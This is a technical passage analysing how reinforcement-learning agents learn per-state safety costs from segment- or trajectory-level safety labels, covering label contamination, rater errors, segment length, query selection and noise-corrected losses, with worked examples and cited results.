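Suppose the rater overlooks the violation in a share β of truly unsafe segments and sees one that isn't there in a share α of truly safe segments, in both cases at random. An unsafe state appears only in unsafe segments, and a share β of these now carry the label "safe". A safe state gets the label "safe" from the safe segments that the rater judges correctly and from the unsafe segments that the rater misjudges. The values become

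- p* = β for unsafe states,
- p* = (1 − ρ)(1 − α) + ρβ for safe states.

With β = 0.1, α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.63, p* is 0.10 for unsafe states and 0.37 × 0.95 + 0.63 × 0.1 = 0.41 for safe ones. Rater errors raise these values from 0 and 0.37, but p* for safe states is still below 1/2.

The gap between the two kinds of state is the second expression minus the first, (1 − ρ)(1 − α − β). Here the rater's random errors reduce it from 0.37 to 0.31. Such errors narrow the gap but don't reverse the order as long as α + β is less than 1. Contamination has a larger effect in this example, since by itself it reduces the gap from 1 to 0.37.

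Rater errors restrict the choice of threshold. With a perfect rater and ρ = 0.63, a threshold of 0.05 classifies every state correctly. With β = 0.1, the same threshold gives cost 0 to every hazard. Anyone who lowers the threshold to undo contamination therefore needs a rough estimate of how often the rater overlooks a violation. A threshold of 1/2 is overly cautious, but it still flags every hazard that the rater notices more than half the time.

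The assumption that errors are random is optimistic. Raters are more likely to miss two seconds of following slightly too closely than a collision, so each hazard has its own β. If they overlook the close following 60% of the time, its p* is 0.6, which is above the threshold of 1/2, so it gets zero cost. If they overlook it 45% of the time, its p* is 0.45, which is higher than the 0.41 of the safe states in the example. The close following then ranks as safer than harmless driving, and no single threshold classifies both correctly. Longer recordings probably make this worse, since a brief incident is easier to overlook in a 500-step drive than in a 20-step clip.

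The published RLSF results show none of these effects because a script rated the trajectories, so α and β were both 0. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback is often noisy and recommend experiments with real people.

### Over-budget labels

With over-budget labels, the noise is two-sided even if the rater is perfect. In the independent example, suppose trajectories have 100 steps, each step is unsafe with probability 1%, and the limit is b = 2. Then p*, the probability that a trajectory containing a given state is within the limit, is 0.74 if the state is unsafe, because at most one of the other 99 steps can be unsafe. If the state is safe, at most two of the others can be unsafe, and p* is 0.92.

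| Labelling rule | p* of unsafe states | p* of safe states | Costs at threshold 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-violation | 0 | 0.37 | 1 for every state |
| Over-budget, b = 2 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0 for every state |

The trajectories are the same in both rows. Under the any-violation rule, copying overestimates the cost of every policy that visits safe states. Under the over-budget rule, the learned cost is 0 whatever the policy does, so the safety guarantee is lost and even a policy that violates at every step would pass.

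The two kinds of state are still ranked correctly, since an unsafe step makes a trajectory more likely to exceed the limit. But the gap between them has narrowed from 0.37 to 0.18, and the right threshold now lies between 0.74 and 0.92. This range depends on the limit, the length of the trajectories and how common hazards are. Someone who doesn't know which rule a rater followed can't tell whether a threshold of 1/2 is too high or too low.

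### What the theory guarantees with and without independence

Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, proved the reduction mentioned earlier, from learning with labelled bags to learning with random one-sided noise. The reduction applies to every class of rules that is learnable with two-sided random noise, and to some others.

The independence assumption makes the reduction simple. Taking one instance from each bag and giving it the bag's label produces independent examples with a constant rate of wrong labels, which algorithms for random noise are designed to handle.

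Sabato and Tishby call the independence assumption "very limiting" and prove two results without it. The first concerns how much data is necessary. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way, and the amount of data needed for learning grows with it. If the classifiers for single instances have VC dimension d, the classifiers that they induce on bags of up to r instances have a VC dimension of at most

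max{16, 2d log₂(2er)},

where e is about 2.718. For d = 10 the bound is about 162 with bags of 50 instances and about 228 with bags of 500. Making the bags ten times as large raises it by only 41%.

The second result concerns computation. Its algorithm gives each instance the label of its bag, with weight 1 if the bag is negative and 1/r if it is positive, and trains an ordinary classifier on the weighted instances. It then uses boosting, which repeats this training many times with different weights on the bags and combines the resulting classifiers. If the ordinary training algorithm can handle arbitrary one-sided noise, the combined classifier provably learns to label bags, however the instances within a bag depend on one another. The method is efficient only in a loose sense, because the theorem requires about 220 million rounds of boosting for 1,000 bags of 500 instances.

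If the surrogate loss counted each copied "unsafe" label as 1/k of a label, RLSF would flag a state only when its unweighted p* was below 1/(k + 1). For 100-step segments, this cut-off is about 0.01 instead of 0.5. In the example with ρ = 0.63, all safe states would then get the right cost. If the rater overlooked 10% of violations, the safe states would still get the right cost, but none of the hazards would, because their p* of 0.1 is above the new cut-off.

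Both of Sabato and Tishby's results are about predicting the labels of new bags. They say explicitly that they do not try to classify instances, so neither result provides costs for single states. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (Goel and Klivans, 2017) later gave efficient algorithms for labelling new bags when the instances in a bag come from different distributions, but it does not provide costs for single states either.

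Doran and Ray also prove the theorem closest to what a cost learner needs. They keep the condition that at least a share g of each safe state's appearances are in safe segments, and let ρ vary from state to state below the limit this sets. Among the classifiers that flag nothing in any safe segment, their learner picks the one that flags the most states in unsafe segments. With enough data it classifies individual states as accurately as desired, and the number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/g. Like the rule that flags a state only if p* is exactly 0, it gives the correct costs in the three-state example but cannot tolerate a rater who overlooks a violation.

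### States near a violation

In a recording of a drive, the contamination rates are far from equal. *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning* (Peng and Zhang, 2019) explicitly assumes that safe instances from positive bags follow the same distribution as instances from negative bags. This assumption fails for driving. Many safe moments of a dangerous drive look like moments of a harmless one, but the seconds before a cut-in, when the car is closing on a small gap at high speed, are common in dangerous drives and rare in harmless ones.

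For a safe state, ρ(s) is the probability that a labelled segment passing through s contains a violation. Suppose the rater labels whole drives and 30% of them are unsafe. The parking space where every drive begins then has ρ = 0.3 and gets cost 0. If 95% of the drives that reach a certain position behind the truck go on to cut in, that position has ρ of at least 0.95 and gets cost 1. The learned cost changes at the point between them where a violation becomes more likely than not. So with trajectory labels and a threshold of 1/2, the learned cost marks states that tend to occur in unsafe trajectories, whether or not those states are themselves violations.

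For states before a violation, this error resembles an early warning, and a later section covers evidence that penalising them can help. The same error also affects states after a violation. Once the car has cut in, easing off to restore a safe distance is correct, but it happens almost only in unsafe drives, so its ρ is near 1. Penalising it comes too late to prevent the violation and may discourage the recovery.

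Recordings that end at the violation avoid this second problem because they contain no recovery to mislabel. But every state leading up to the violation still gets the same label as the violation. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) considers this setting, with labels that record whether a safety monitor halted the episode after detecting a violation, and treats finding the per-step costs as a credit assignment problem.

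Contamination also depends on how good the policy was when the rater labelled its trajectories. If all trajectories begin in the same state, that state's ρ equals the fraction of unsafe trajectories in the data. When this fraction is above one half, the start state gets cost 1, which no policy can avoid. Chirra and colleagues set the cost limit to 0 in seven of their benchmark tasks, where a start state with cost 1 would make every policy count as unsafe. In their driving tasks, an untrained policy was so dangerous that the rater would have had to label every long segment unsafe. All states would then have had ρ = 1, so Chirra and colleagues used labels for single steps instead.

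### States that no label can separate

A safe state with ρ = 1 has p* = 0, as a hazard does. Doran and Ray illustrate this with images labelled by whether they contain a spoon. If every image with a spoon also shows a fork, and no other image shows a fork, the labels fit "fork" as well as "spoon". The same problem would arise in driving if a car flashed its headlights before every dangerous overtaking manoeuvre and at no other time. Cost functions that penalise the overtaking, the flashing, or both would all label each recorded drive the same way.

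This limit applies to every method that learns from the labels alone. The likelihood loss is 0 for each of the three cost functions, so it can't distinguish the right one from the other two. Copying is at least cautious, since it gives cost 1 to both states. A method that looks for the smallest set of unsafe states that explains the labels could mark only the flashing headlights as unsafe and give overtaking cost 0.

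Such states also seem to cause much of the known computational difficulty. Researchers have proved that several versions of multiple-instance learning are intractable in the worst case. Doran and Ray observe that the proofs they examined all rely on negative instances that appear only in positive bags, and they conjecture that these instances make the general problem hard.

Theoretical results can only exclude such states by assumption, but an agent that collects its own data could in principle resolve the ambiguity. One drive labelled "safe" in which the car flashes its headlights and then stays in its lane would show that the flashing is harmless. But the learned cost influences which drives take place, so this one may never happen.

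### Why overestimates tend to last

Chirra and colleagues describe a feedback loop between the cost function and the data. If the learned cost is too high in some region, the policy learns to avoid the region, so the rater sees no new trajectories there and the error remains uncorrected. If the learned cost is too low, the policy keeps visiting the region and the rater labels more segments from it as unsafe, which raises the learned cost.

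A safe state that has appeared 40 times in safe segments and 60 times in unsafe ones has p* = 0.4, so its cost is 1. Another 20 appearances in safe segments would raise p* to 1/2 and lower the cost to 0. As the policy improves, more of its trajectories would be safe, so it would easily supply these 20 appearances if it still visited the state. But the cost drives the policy away, so the counts don't change. This weakens the argument that contamination will fade with more data, because the additional data don't cover the states whose cost is too high.

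The evidence for the loop is an experiment on the size of the buffer that stores the labelled states. When the buffer held only 100,000 states, or about two rounds of data collection, the policies became overly conservative. Chirra and colleagues hypothesize that discarding old labels makes the classifier forget what it had learned about some regions, and that the feedback loop then preserves any overestimates that result. The experiment varied only the buffer size, so it can't show how much each cause contributed.

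A larger buffer limits forgetting by keeping old "safe" labels, but it can't supply new labels for states the policy no longer visits. To correct an overestimated cost, the agent has to enter states that its cost function marks as unsafe. This is harmless in a simulator but dangerous on a real road, where some of those states are in fact unsafe.

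## Choosing segment length and which trajectories to label

The contamination rates depend largely on how long a segment each label covers and which trajectories the rater sees. Both are chosen during data collection, and changing either one doesn't require changing the loss or the classifier.

### What a shorter segment saves and costs

Suppose a violation lasts m consecutive steps and starts at a random point in a segment of length k. It then touches 1 + (m − 1)/k segments on average. These contain k + m − 1 steps, of which m are unsafe, so k − 1 safe steps get a wrong label. Each violation therefore produces about 19 wrong labels with 20-step segments and 49 with 50-step segments, however long it lasts.

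Shorter segments help most with the states just before a violation. A state d steps earlier shares a segment with the violation with probability 1 − d/k, or never if d is at least k. If a fraction q of the visits to that state lead to a violation d steps later, and no other violation is close by, then

ρ = q(1 − d/k).

In the previous section's example, 95% of drives that reach the position behind the truck go on to cut in. Suppose the cut-in comes 10 steps later.

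| Segment length k | Judgements per 500-step drive | ρ | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (whole drive) | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The learned cost is correct for segments of up to 21 steps, but this depends on the random segment boundaries. If the cut-in always came at step 212 and every drive were split into the same 20-step segments, steps 202 and 212 would always share a segment, and ρ would be 0.95 again. Starting the segments at a random offset in each drive avoids this.

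A yes-or-no label carries the most information when both answers are equally likely. If steps are independent and each has a 0.2% chance of being unsafe, that happens with segments of about 350 steps. At that length, ρ also reaches one half, and copying labels starts to give every safe state the wrong cost. Copying therefore requires shorter segments, whose labels each carry less information.

The extra effort is smaller than the number of judgements suggests, because the rater has to watch the whole drive anyway.

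### The lengths RLSF used

Chirra and colleagues recommend whole-trajectory labels for simple tasks and shorter segments for long tasks with rare violations. In their main experiments, they used only the two extremes of segment length. For each task, the table gives the average number of trajectories the rater saw and the number of labels this implies if every episode runs to its full length.

| Task | Trajectories shown | Steps per episode | Segment length | Labels |
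|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 500 | 500 | 890 |
| Car Circle | 1,063 | 500 | 500 | 1,063 |
| Biased Pendulum | 3,939 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,939 |
| Blocked Swimmer | 647 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 647 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,113 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,113 |
| Hopper | 1,925 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,925 |
| Walker2d | 4,170 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,170 |
| Point Goal | 7,892 | 1,000 | 1 | 7.9 million |
| Car Goal | 3,867 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.9 million |
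| Point Push | 6,409 | 1,000 | 1 | 6.4 million |
| Car Push | 3,368 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.4 million |
| Driving: blocked road | 6,242 | 100 | 1 | 620,000 |
| Driving: overtaking | 2,912 | 100 | 1 | 290,000 |
| Driving: lane change | 3,511 | 100 | 1 | 350,000 |

When segments have length one, every state has its own label, so no credit assignment is needed. Half of the 14 tasks use such segments, so they test ordinary classification and don't test the effect of copying a segment's label to all its states. Labeling every state by hand would also be slow. A person who judged one step of Point Goal per second would need about 274 eight-hour days.

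Chirra and colleagues chose single-step segments because collisions in the Goal and Push tasks are brief and the untrained policy in the driving tasks is very unsafe.

A further reason seems to apply in the Goal and Push tasks. The seven tasks with whole-episode labels all have a cost limit of 0, so a good policy has no violations and raters eventually label most of its episodes safe. In Point Goal the limit is 40, and even a policy trained on the true cost spent about 34 steps per episode in violation. Under the any-violation rule, a rater would label nearly every episode of that policy unsafe. More training would not help, because the policy already meets the cost limit.

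The segment-length test in Point Goal, where long segments inflated the learned cost and hurt the policy, fits this explanation. The test doesn't show that Point Goal needs single-step segments. If 34 unsafe steps were scattered independently over 1,000, ρ would stay below one half for segments of up to about 20 steps, and using 20-step segments would reduce the judgements per episode from 1,000 to 50. Real collisions last several steps in a row, so the unsafe steps are grouped into fewer collisions and the segments could probably be longer still. Segments would have to be shorter early in training, when collisions are more common.

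The seven whole-episode tasks are also easy because each constrains a single quantity, either the robot's position or its speed. Haroon and Fleming give a similar explanation for the success of their whole-trajectory labels. Their 200 labels yield about 200,000 weakly labelled states, and they found that a few easily separated features of the state determine whether a trajectory is safe in their tasks. If the cost depends only on speed, for example, a network can average the contradictory labels over many different states with the same speed. A cost that depends on a particular combination of speed, gap and road layout leaves far fewer similar states to average over.

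### Checkpoints every 20, 40 or 100 steps

Low and colleagues tested labelling density with TraCeS, which fits a trajectory's label without copying it to each state. Their rater applies the over-budget rule to prefixes, which run from the start of the trajectory to a checkpoint. If the prefix ending at step 20 is acceptable and the one ending at step 40 is not, the trajectory crossed the limit at some step from 21 to 40. The label can change only once, so a human rater would only have to name the first checkpoint at which the trajectory had exceeded the limit.

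They kept the number of labelled trajectories at 1,000 and varied the checkpoint spacing. The episodes have 1,000 steps, and the cost limit is 25.

| Task | Reward at 20 / 40 / 100 steps | Cost at 20 / 40 / 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,522 / 2,767 / 2,803 | 16.3 / 14.3 / 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,086 / 2,131 / 1,991 | 21.3 / 28.3 / 22.6 |
| Hopper | 1,426 / 1,505 / 1,502 | 18.0 / 24.5 / 26.3 |
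| Walker2d | 1,657 / 1,398 / 1,380 | 22.6 / 29.6 / 28.0 |

With checkpoints every 20 steps, all four tasks stay within the limit. At 100 steps, Hopper and Walker2d exceed it slightly, and Walker2d also loses about a sixth of its reward. Low and colleagues suggest that good Walker2d policies operate close to the limit, so small errors in the learned cost matter more.

These differences are not very reliable. Each figure is an average over eight runs, and Hopper's cost at 100 steps has a standard deviation of 20.2, so its rise from 18.0 to 26.3 could easily be chance. The clearest difference in the table is Ant's higher reward with sparser labels. Copying is probably more sensitive to label spacing than TraCeS is, because copying can't assign credit within a segment.

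With a single label at the end of each episode, even 5,000 labelled trajectories were not always enough to keep the cost under the limit. Ant's cost was 16.6, but HalfCheetah's averaged 50.8, twice the limit, with a standard deviation of 51.6. In two shorter tasks, AntRun's cost was slightly over the limit at 26.6 and CarRun's was well under it at 6.2.

### Reasons not to go too short

Research on comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two segments, gives some evidence that segments can also be too short. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) present an error bound and a small experiment that both favour intermediate lengths, though they also argue that short segments are easier to judge and that many short ones yield more information than a few long ones of the same total length.

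One cause is that their raters judge what they see plus a guess about what comes next. In a segment of L steps, the guess has weight γ^(L−1). With γ = 0.99, this is 0.91 for 10 steps and 0.37 for 100, so errors in the guess matter much more in short segments. Safety labels could have a similar problem, since a single frame of a car behind a truck may not show whether the gap is closing. Long segments are a problem in their method partly because, unlike copying labels, it multiplies one probability ratio per step.

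*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes the trade-off slightly differently, saying that longer segments make credit assignment harder but each show a more varied combination of events. In its experiments with synthetic labels, the benefit of longer segments ranged from large to none. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) hypothesizes that comparing full trajectories caused noise in its results. None of this work used safety labels, so it doesn't suggest a particular length for them.

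### Labelling trajectories with unfamiliar states

During training, the agent produces far more trajectories than a rater can watch. RLSF shows the rater only those that contain enough states unlike any the rater has labelled before. Chirra and colleagues call this novelty sampling.

Continuous states almost never repeat exactly, so RLSF first groups them with SimHash, which multiplies the state vector by a random matrix with n rows and keeps only the signs of the results as an n-bit code. Two state vectors at an angle θ get the same code with probability (1 − θ/180°)ⁿ. At 5 degrees, that is 57% with 20 bits and 16% with 64 bits, so a longer code makes more states count as new. The code doesn't depend on the vector's length, so doubling every number in a state leaves its code unchanged.

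After each round of data collection, RLSF proceeds as follows.

1. Compute the code of every state in each new trajectory.
2. Count the states whose code has never appeared in a labelled trajectory.
3. If there are at least e of them, show the trajectory to the rater, where e is a number set in advance.
4. Add the codes of the newly labelled trajectories to the record.

(The pseudocode in Chirra and colleagues' paper has the test in step 2 the wrong way round. It looks for codes that have already appeared, and since the record starts empty, it would never query anything.)

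The codes use only the state, because including the action made the results worse. The number of queries has no preset limit. It falls as the policy visits fewer unfamiliar states, and querying stops when no trajectory qualifies, so the total is hard to predict. When Low and colleagues ran RLSF in their own set-up, it requested labels for 6,690 trajectories in Hopper and 15,227 in Walker2d, more than three times as many as in the original experiments.

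Chirra and colleagues found that novelty sampling, with about 1,950 queries, beat four alternatives that had a budget of 2,000. The alternatives chose trajectories either at random or by entropy, and either spread their queries evenly over the rounds or made more of them in the early rounds. Entropy measures how undecided the classifier is about a state, and is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.47 bits at p = 0.9. Entropy sampling picks the trajectories with the highest average entropy. Among the alternatives, entropy sampling beat random choice, and making more queries early beat spreading them evenly.

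The comparison used only three runs per method. It also can't separate the effect of which trajectories novelty sampling picks from the effect of when it picks them, and timing matters, since front-loading helped the other methods too.

When trajectory labels are copied to states, entropy cannot distinguish a state the network has seen too little of from one that has received many contradictory labels, because p may be near 0.5 in both cases. More labels will fix the first problem, but they will not fix the second if they arrive in the same proportions.

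### Labelling trajectories with uncertain costs

TraCeS has the rater label the trajectories whose predicted costs have the highest coefficient of variation. Its network outputs a probability distribution for the cost of each step. To compute the coefficient for a trajectory, TraCeS adds up the means and the variances of these distributions, then divides the square root of the total variance by the total mean.

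The distributions are log-normal, so the score of a single step is √(exp(σ²) − 1), where σ is a spread parameter. With σ = 1, this is 1.31. A trajectory of 1,000 identical steps would score 1.31/√1000, or about 0.04, while one with nearly all its predicted cost in a single step would score close to 1.31. The method therefore favours trajectories whose predicted cost is concentrated in a few uncertain steps, whether the total is high or low.

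Low and colleagues compared this with random selection on 12 tasks, with 1,000 labelled trajectories each. The table shows six of the tasks, again with a limit of 25.

| Task | Reward, random | Reward, selected | Cost, random | Cost, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,293 | 1,426 | 31.1 | 18.0 |
| BallRun | 402 | 414 | 30.8 | 24.3 |
| Walker2d | 1,361 | 1,657 | 18.9 | 22.6 |
| CarCircle2 | 14.3 | 15.1 | 14.8 | 22.6 |
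| HalfCheetah | 2,152 | 2,086 | 22.4 | 21.3 |
| PointCircle2 | 40.8 | 39.5 | 17.0 | 22.1 |

Random selection exceeded the limit in Hopper and BallRun, while selecting by coefficient of variation met it in all 12 tasks. Low and colleagues explain that early trajectories in these two tasks can contain large, concentrated violations, so it matters which ones are labeled. In the other ten tasks, random selection also met the limit. Selecting by coefficient of variation usually gave slightly more reward in those tasks, but in PointCircle2 it gave a lower reward and a higher cost. It therefore seems a useful safeguard when labels are scarce, with modest benefits otherwise.

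Both comparisons used scripts as raters, and a script is no more likely to mislabel a borderline case than a clear one. In *S-EPOA* (2024), people compared pairs of video segments and made more mistakes when the segments were closer in quality. The paper warns that choosing "informative" queries can make such mistakes more common. If the trajectories with uncertain costs are also hard for people to judge, selecting them will increase the rater's error rate, and these experiments would not have detected the increase.

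### How selection changes p*

Choosing trajectories changes the mix of safe and unsafe segments, and p* depends on that mix. Suppose the rater sees unsafe segments r times as often as safe ones, compared with labelling everything, and that selection depends on nothing else. For a safe state, the odds of appearing in an unsafe segment are then multiplied by r:

ρ′/(1 − ρ′) = r × ρ/(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the contamination rate without selection and ρ′ the rate with it. The cut-off of 1/2 for ρ′ corresponds to a cut-off of 1/(1 + r) for ρ. If selection doubles the share of unsafe segments relative to safe ones, it falls to 1/3, and a safe state with ρ = 0.4 wrongly gets cost 1. If selection favours safe segments by the same factor, the cut-off rises to 2/3.

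Showing the rater more safe segments would reduce the overestimation bias, provided that those segments pass through the contaminated states. It would not make unsafe states look safer, because their p* stays at 0, or at β if the rater overlooks a share β of unsafe segments.

Novelty sampling probably does the opposite. As the policy improves, its trajectories become safer and more familiar, so RLSF stops requesting labels just when most new ones would be "safe". A state becomes familiar after one appearance, but a safe state needs at least half of its labels to be correct to be classified correctly. A contaminated state can still get "safe" labels when it appears in a trajectory selected for other reasons, but RLSF never requests a label because that state's classification is uncertain.

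Losses that fit the trajectory label directly are less affected by this problem. Choosing which trajectories to label doesn't change the correct label for each one, so the cost function that explains all the labels is still the correct solution. When each state instead copies its trajectory's label, the solution depends on the mix of trajectories chosen.

### Picking a segment length from a pilot sample

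A small pilot can estimate the contamination for every candidate length before the main labelling starts.

1. Record about 100 trajectories from the current policy. If possible, add some from a partly trained one, since contamination changes as the policy improves.
2. Ask the rater to mark the start and end of every violation. A program can then work out the any-violation label for any segment length, so the rater has to watch each trajectory only once.
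3. Group similar states, for instance with a short SimHash code. Each group should contain visits from many different trajectories, because a group with one visit always has ρ equal to 0 or 1.
4. For each candidate length, cut the trajectories at random offsets and compute ρ for the safe states in each group. Count the safe steps in groups where ρ exceeds 1/2 and divide by the number of trajectories. The result estimates the overestimation bias in steps per trajectory.
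5. Choose the longest segments with an acceptable bias. With a cost limit of 25, a bias of 2 steps is tolerable and a bias of 20 is not. With a limit of 0, even a small bias is a problem if the policy can't avoid the states that cause it.
6. Have the rater label some unmarked segments of the chosen length and compare the answers with the marks. If the rater now misses many violations, use shorter segments.
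7. Repeat the pilot when the policy has changed substantially. If only single steps give an acceptable bias, copying saves the rater no work, and a loss that fits the segment's label directly is the better option.

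## Correcting the state classifier for label noise

Some contamination remains whenever one label covers several steps. Someone who knows roughly how much there is can correct for it after rating by changing the threshold, the loss or the cost limit. Most of these corrections assume that every safe state has the same contamination rate ρ. That is false for recordings of drives, but the constant-rate case shows what each correction does.

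### Moving the threshold

If the network can't distinguish between the states in a group, and a share h of them are truly safe, its output for the group is (1 − ρ)h, because p* is 1 − ρ for safe states and 0 for unsafe ones. So h is above 1/2 exactly when the output is above (1 − ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.63 the right threshold is 0.185, halfway between the outputs for hazards (0) and safe states (0.37).

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved the version for errors in both directions. If safe states lose their label at rate ρ₊ and unsafe states lose theirs at rate ρ₋, the best threshold is

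(1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2.

This correction handles raters who make mistakes. In the earlier example where p* was 0.10 for unsafe states and 0.41 for safe ones, it sets the threshold at 0.26. It also handles over-budget labels, setting the threshold at 0.83 when p* is 0.74 for unsafe states and 0.92 for safe ones.

The shift also corrects the three-state example, where three of the seven appearances of safe states have the wrong label. The average ρ is therefore 0.43, and the threshold drops to 0.29. State B, with p* = 0.33, now gets cost 0, and all three costs are correct.

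If the rater misses a hazard in a share β of cases, then p* = β for that hazard, and it gets cost 1 as long as β is at most the threshold. Lowering the threshold therefore lowers the highest miss rate at which a hazard still gets cost 1.

| Contamination ρ | Threshold, and highest tolerable miss rate | Equivalent weight of an "unsafe" label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.63 | 0.185 | 0.23 |
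| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The corrected threshold also treats a missed hazard and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose 5% of a group are hazards, the rest are safe, and ρ = 0.5. The output is 0.475, so the group gets cost 1 at a threshold of 1/2 but cost 0 at the corrected threshold of 0.25. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) extends the theory to errors of unequal importance. If one missed hazard counts as much as k false alarms, the threshold becomes (1 − ρ)k/(k + 1), and this group gets cost 1 only if k exceeds 19.

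The last column of the table shows how to make the same change by keeping the threshold at 1/2 and giving each "unsafe" label (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) times the weight of a "safe" label in the loss. Sabato and Tishby's weight of 1/r is a correction of this kind. For 100-step segments, a weight of 1/100 would be correct for a contamination rate of 0.98, which is well above the 0.63 in the independent example.

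For a table of states, weighted training and a shifted threshold give identical costs. For a neural network, weighting is probably safer, because a shifted threshold depends on the network accurately distinguishing, say, 0.15 from 0.22. Natarajan and colleagues also proved an error bound for weighted training with losses such as cross-entropy, which holds as long as the noise rates are constant within each class.

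### An unbiased loss

The other method in the 2013 paper changes the loss so that noisy labels give the right loss on average. Write ℓ(safe) for the loss the network would incur on a state if its label were "safe", and ℓ(unsafe) for the loss if it were "unsafe". With one-sided noise, the corrected loss is

- [ℓ(safe) − ρℓ(unsafe)]/(1 − ρ) for a state labelled "safe",
- ℓ(unsafe) for a state labelled "unsafe".

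To check it, consider a truly safe state. It gets the label "safe" with probability 1 − ρ and "unsafe" with probability ρ, so its expected loss is

(1 − ρ) × [ℓ(safe) − ρℓ(unsafe)]/(1 − ρ) + ρℓ(unsafe) = ℓ(safe).

A truly unsafe state always gets the label "unsafe" and incurs ℓ(unsafe). Both expectations are what correct labels would have produced.

For example, suppose ρ = 0.63 and p = 0.9 for a safe state. The ordinary cross-entropy is 0.105 under a "safe" label and 2.303 under an "unsafe" one. The corrected loss for a "safe" label is (0.105 − 0.63 × 2.303)/0.37, or about −3.64. Out of 100 appearances, the 37 labeled "safe" contribute −3.64 each and the 63 labeled "unsafe" contribute 2.303 each, so the average is 0.105, the same as the ordinary loss under a "safe" label.

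So the average is right, but the individual terms are large and have opposite signs. The variance of the corrected loss on a safe state is

[ℓ(unsafe) − ℓ(safe)]² × ρ/(1 − ρ).

The last factor is 1.7 at ρ = 0.63 and 99 at ρ = 0.99. The problem is worse than this factor suggests because all states in a segment get a copy of the same label, so their errors don't cancel. The average is still unbiased, but its precision depends more on the number of segments than on the number of states.

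A separate problem is that the corrected loss can be negative even when the original loss is always positive, as *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out. With cross-entropy, the corrected loss goes to minus infinity as p approaches 1 for a state labelled "safe", because ℓ(unsafe) grows without bound. A network that can memorise its training data can therefore keep lowering its loss by becoming ever more confident about the states labelled "safe", regardless of the effect on its other predictions.

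Even a table of states runs into it. For one state, the corrected cross-entropy is lowest at

p = p*/(1 − ρ),

if that is at most 1. Comparing this with 1/2 is the same as comparing p* with (1 − ρ)/2, so the corrected loss and the shifted threshold assign the same costs. But a safe state that by chance has slightly more "safe" labels than expected has p* above 1 − ρ, and its loss then falls without limit as p approaches 1. The cost of that state is still correct, but the total loss no longer tells anyone how well training is going. Squared error avoids this because it is bounded.

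Natarajan and colleagues tested the two methods on six small benchmark data sets, and neither was consistently better. They flipped 30% of the labels in one class and 10% in the other. On a heart-disease data set, the corrected logistic loss reached 84.4% accuracy and a weighted classifier reached 57.0%. On a thyroid data set, the corrected loss reached 80.3% and the weighted classifier 92.5%. The label errors in these tests were independent of one another, unlike the errors in copied labels.

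### Treating unsafe segments as unlabelled

An "unsafe" label on a long segment gives very little information about any one state in it. Positive-unlabelled learning avoids relying on such labels by using a set of known positives and an unlabelled set that mixes positives and negatives. Here the positives are the states from safe segments, and the unlabelled set contains all recorded states.

The difficulty is to estimate the loss on unsafe states without having any labelled ones. Let κ be the share of all states that are safe. Charging every state ℓ(unsafe) gives the wanted loss on unsafe states plus an unwanted part from the safe ones. The safe segments show how large the unwanted part is, so it can be subtracted:

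total loss = κ × A[ℓ(safe)] + (U[ℓ(unsafe)] − κ × A[ℓ(unsafe)]),

where A is the average over states in safe segments and U the average over all states. Peng and Zhang derived this estimator for bags of instances, under their assumption that safe instances look alike in every bag.

It is the unbiased loss in another form. When ρ is constant, the share of states labelled "safe" is κ(1 − ρ), and substituting this turns one formula into the other. The designer has to supply the share of positives, κ, instead of the noise rate, ρ, as *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) also notes. In the example with 100-step segments and a 1% hazard rate, κ is 0.99 and 36.6% of states are labelled "safe", so ρ = 1 − 0.366/0.99 = 0.63.

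The bracket estimates a loss, which can't be negative, but in a finite sample the estimate can fall below zero. When hazards are rare, it is a small difference between two large averages. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) uses a version from earlier work that keeps the bracket from falling below zero by more than a small tolerance. Peng and Zhang instead recommend a bounded loss. When they trained their network with cross-entropy, its estimated training loss soon fell while its test loss rose. Squared error greatly reduced this overfitting.

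On images, the method was nearly as accurate as training with a correct label for every instance. Peng and Zhang put one to nine images in each bag and combined the estimator with a penalty for contradicting the bag labels. On handwritten digits, the error rate for single images was 1.7%, compared with 1.2% when training with instance labels. On photographs of house numbers, it was 10.2%, compared with 8.4%. However, they drew the images at random, so their assumption held by construction, and in most of the experiments they supplied the true κ.

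In experiments that varied κ, overestimates usually hurt accuracy less than underestimates did. That result doesn't carry over to safety, because a higher κ makes the classifier label more states safe, so an overestimate risks missing hazards.

Reward learning has the same one-sided label noise. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's states from the agent's, and the agent gets reward for states that look like the expert's. Every state the agent visits is labelled "failure", including the good ones, and the share of good ones grows as the agent improves. Xu and Denil used a positive-unlabelled classifier, which treats the agent's states as unlabelled. In a simulated task where a robot arm lifts an object, the ordinary classifier increasingly rejected expert demonstrations it had not been trained on, while the positive-unlabelled classifier kept accepting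 them. The policy trained with the positive-unlabelled classifier came close to the expert's performance.

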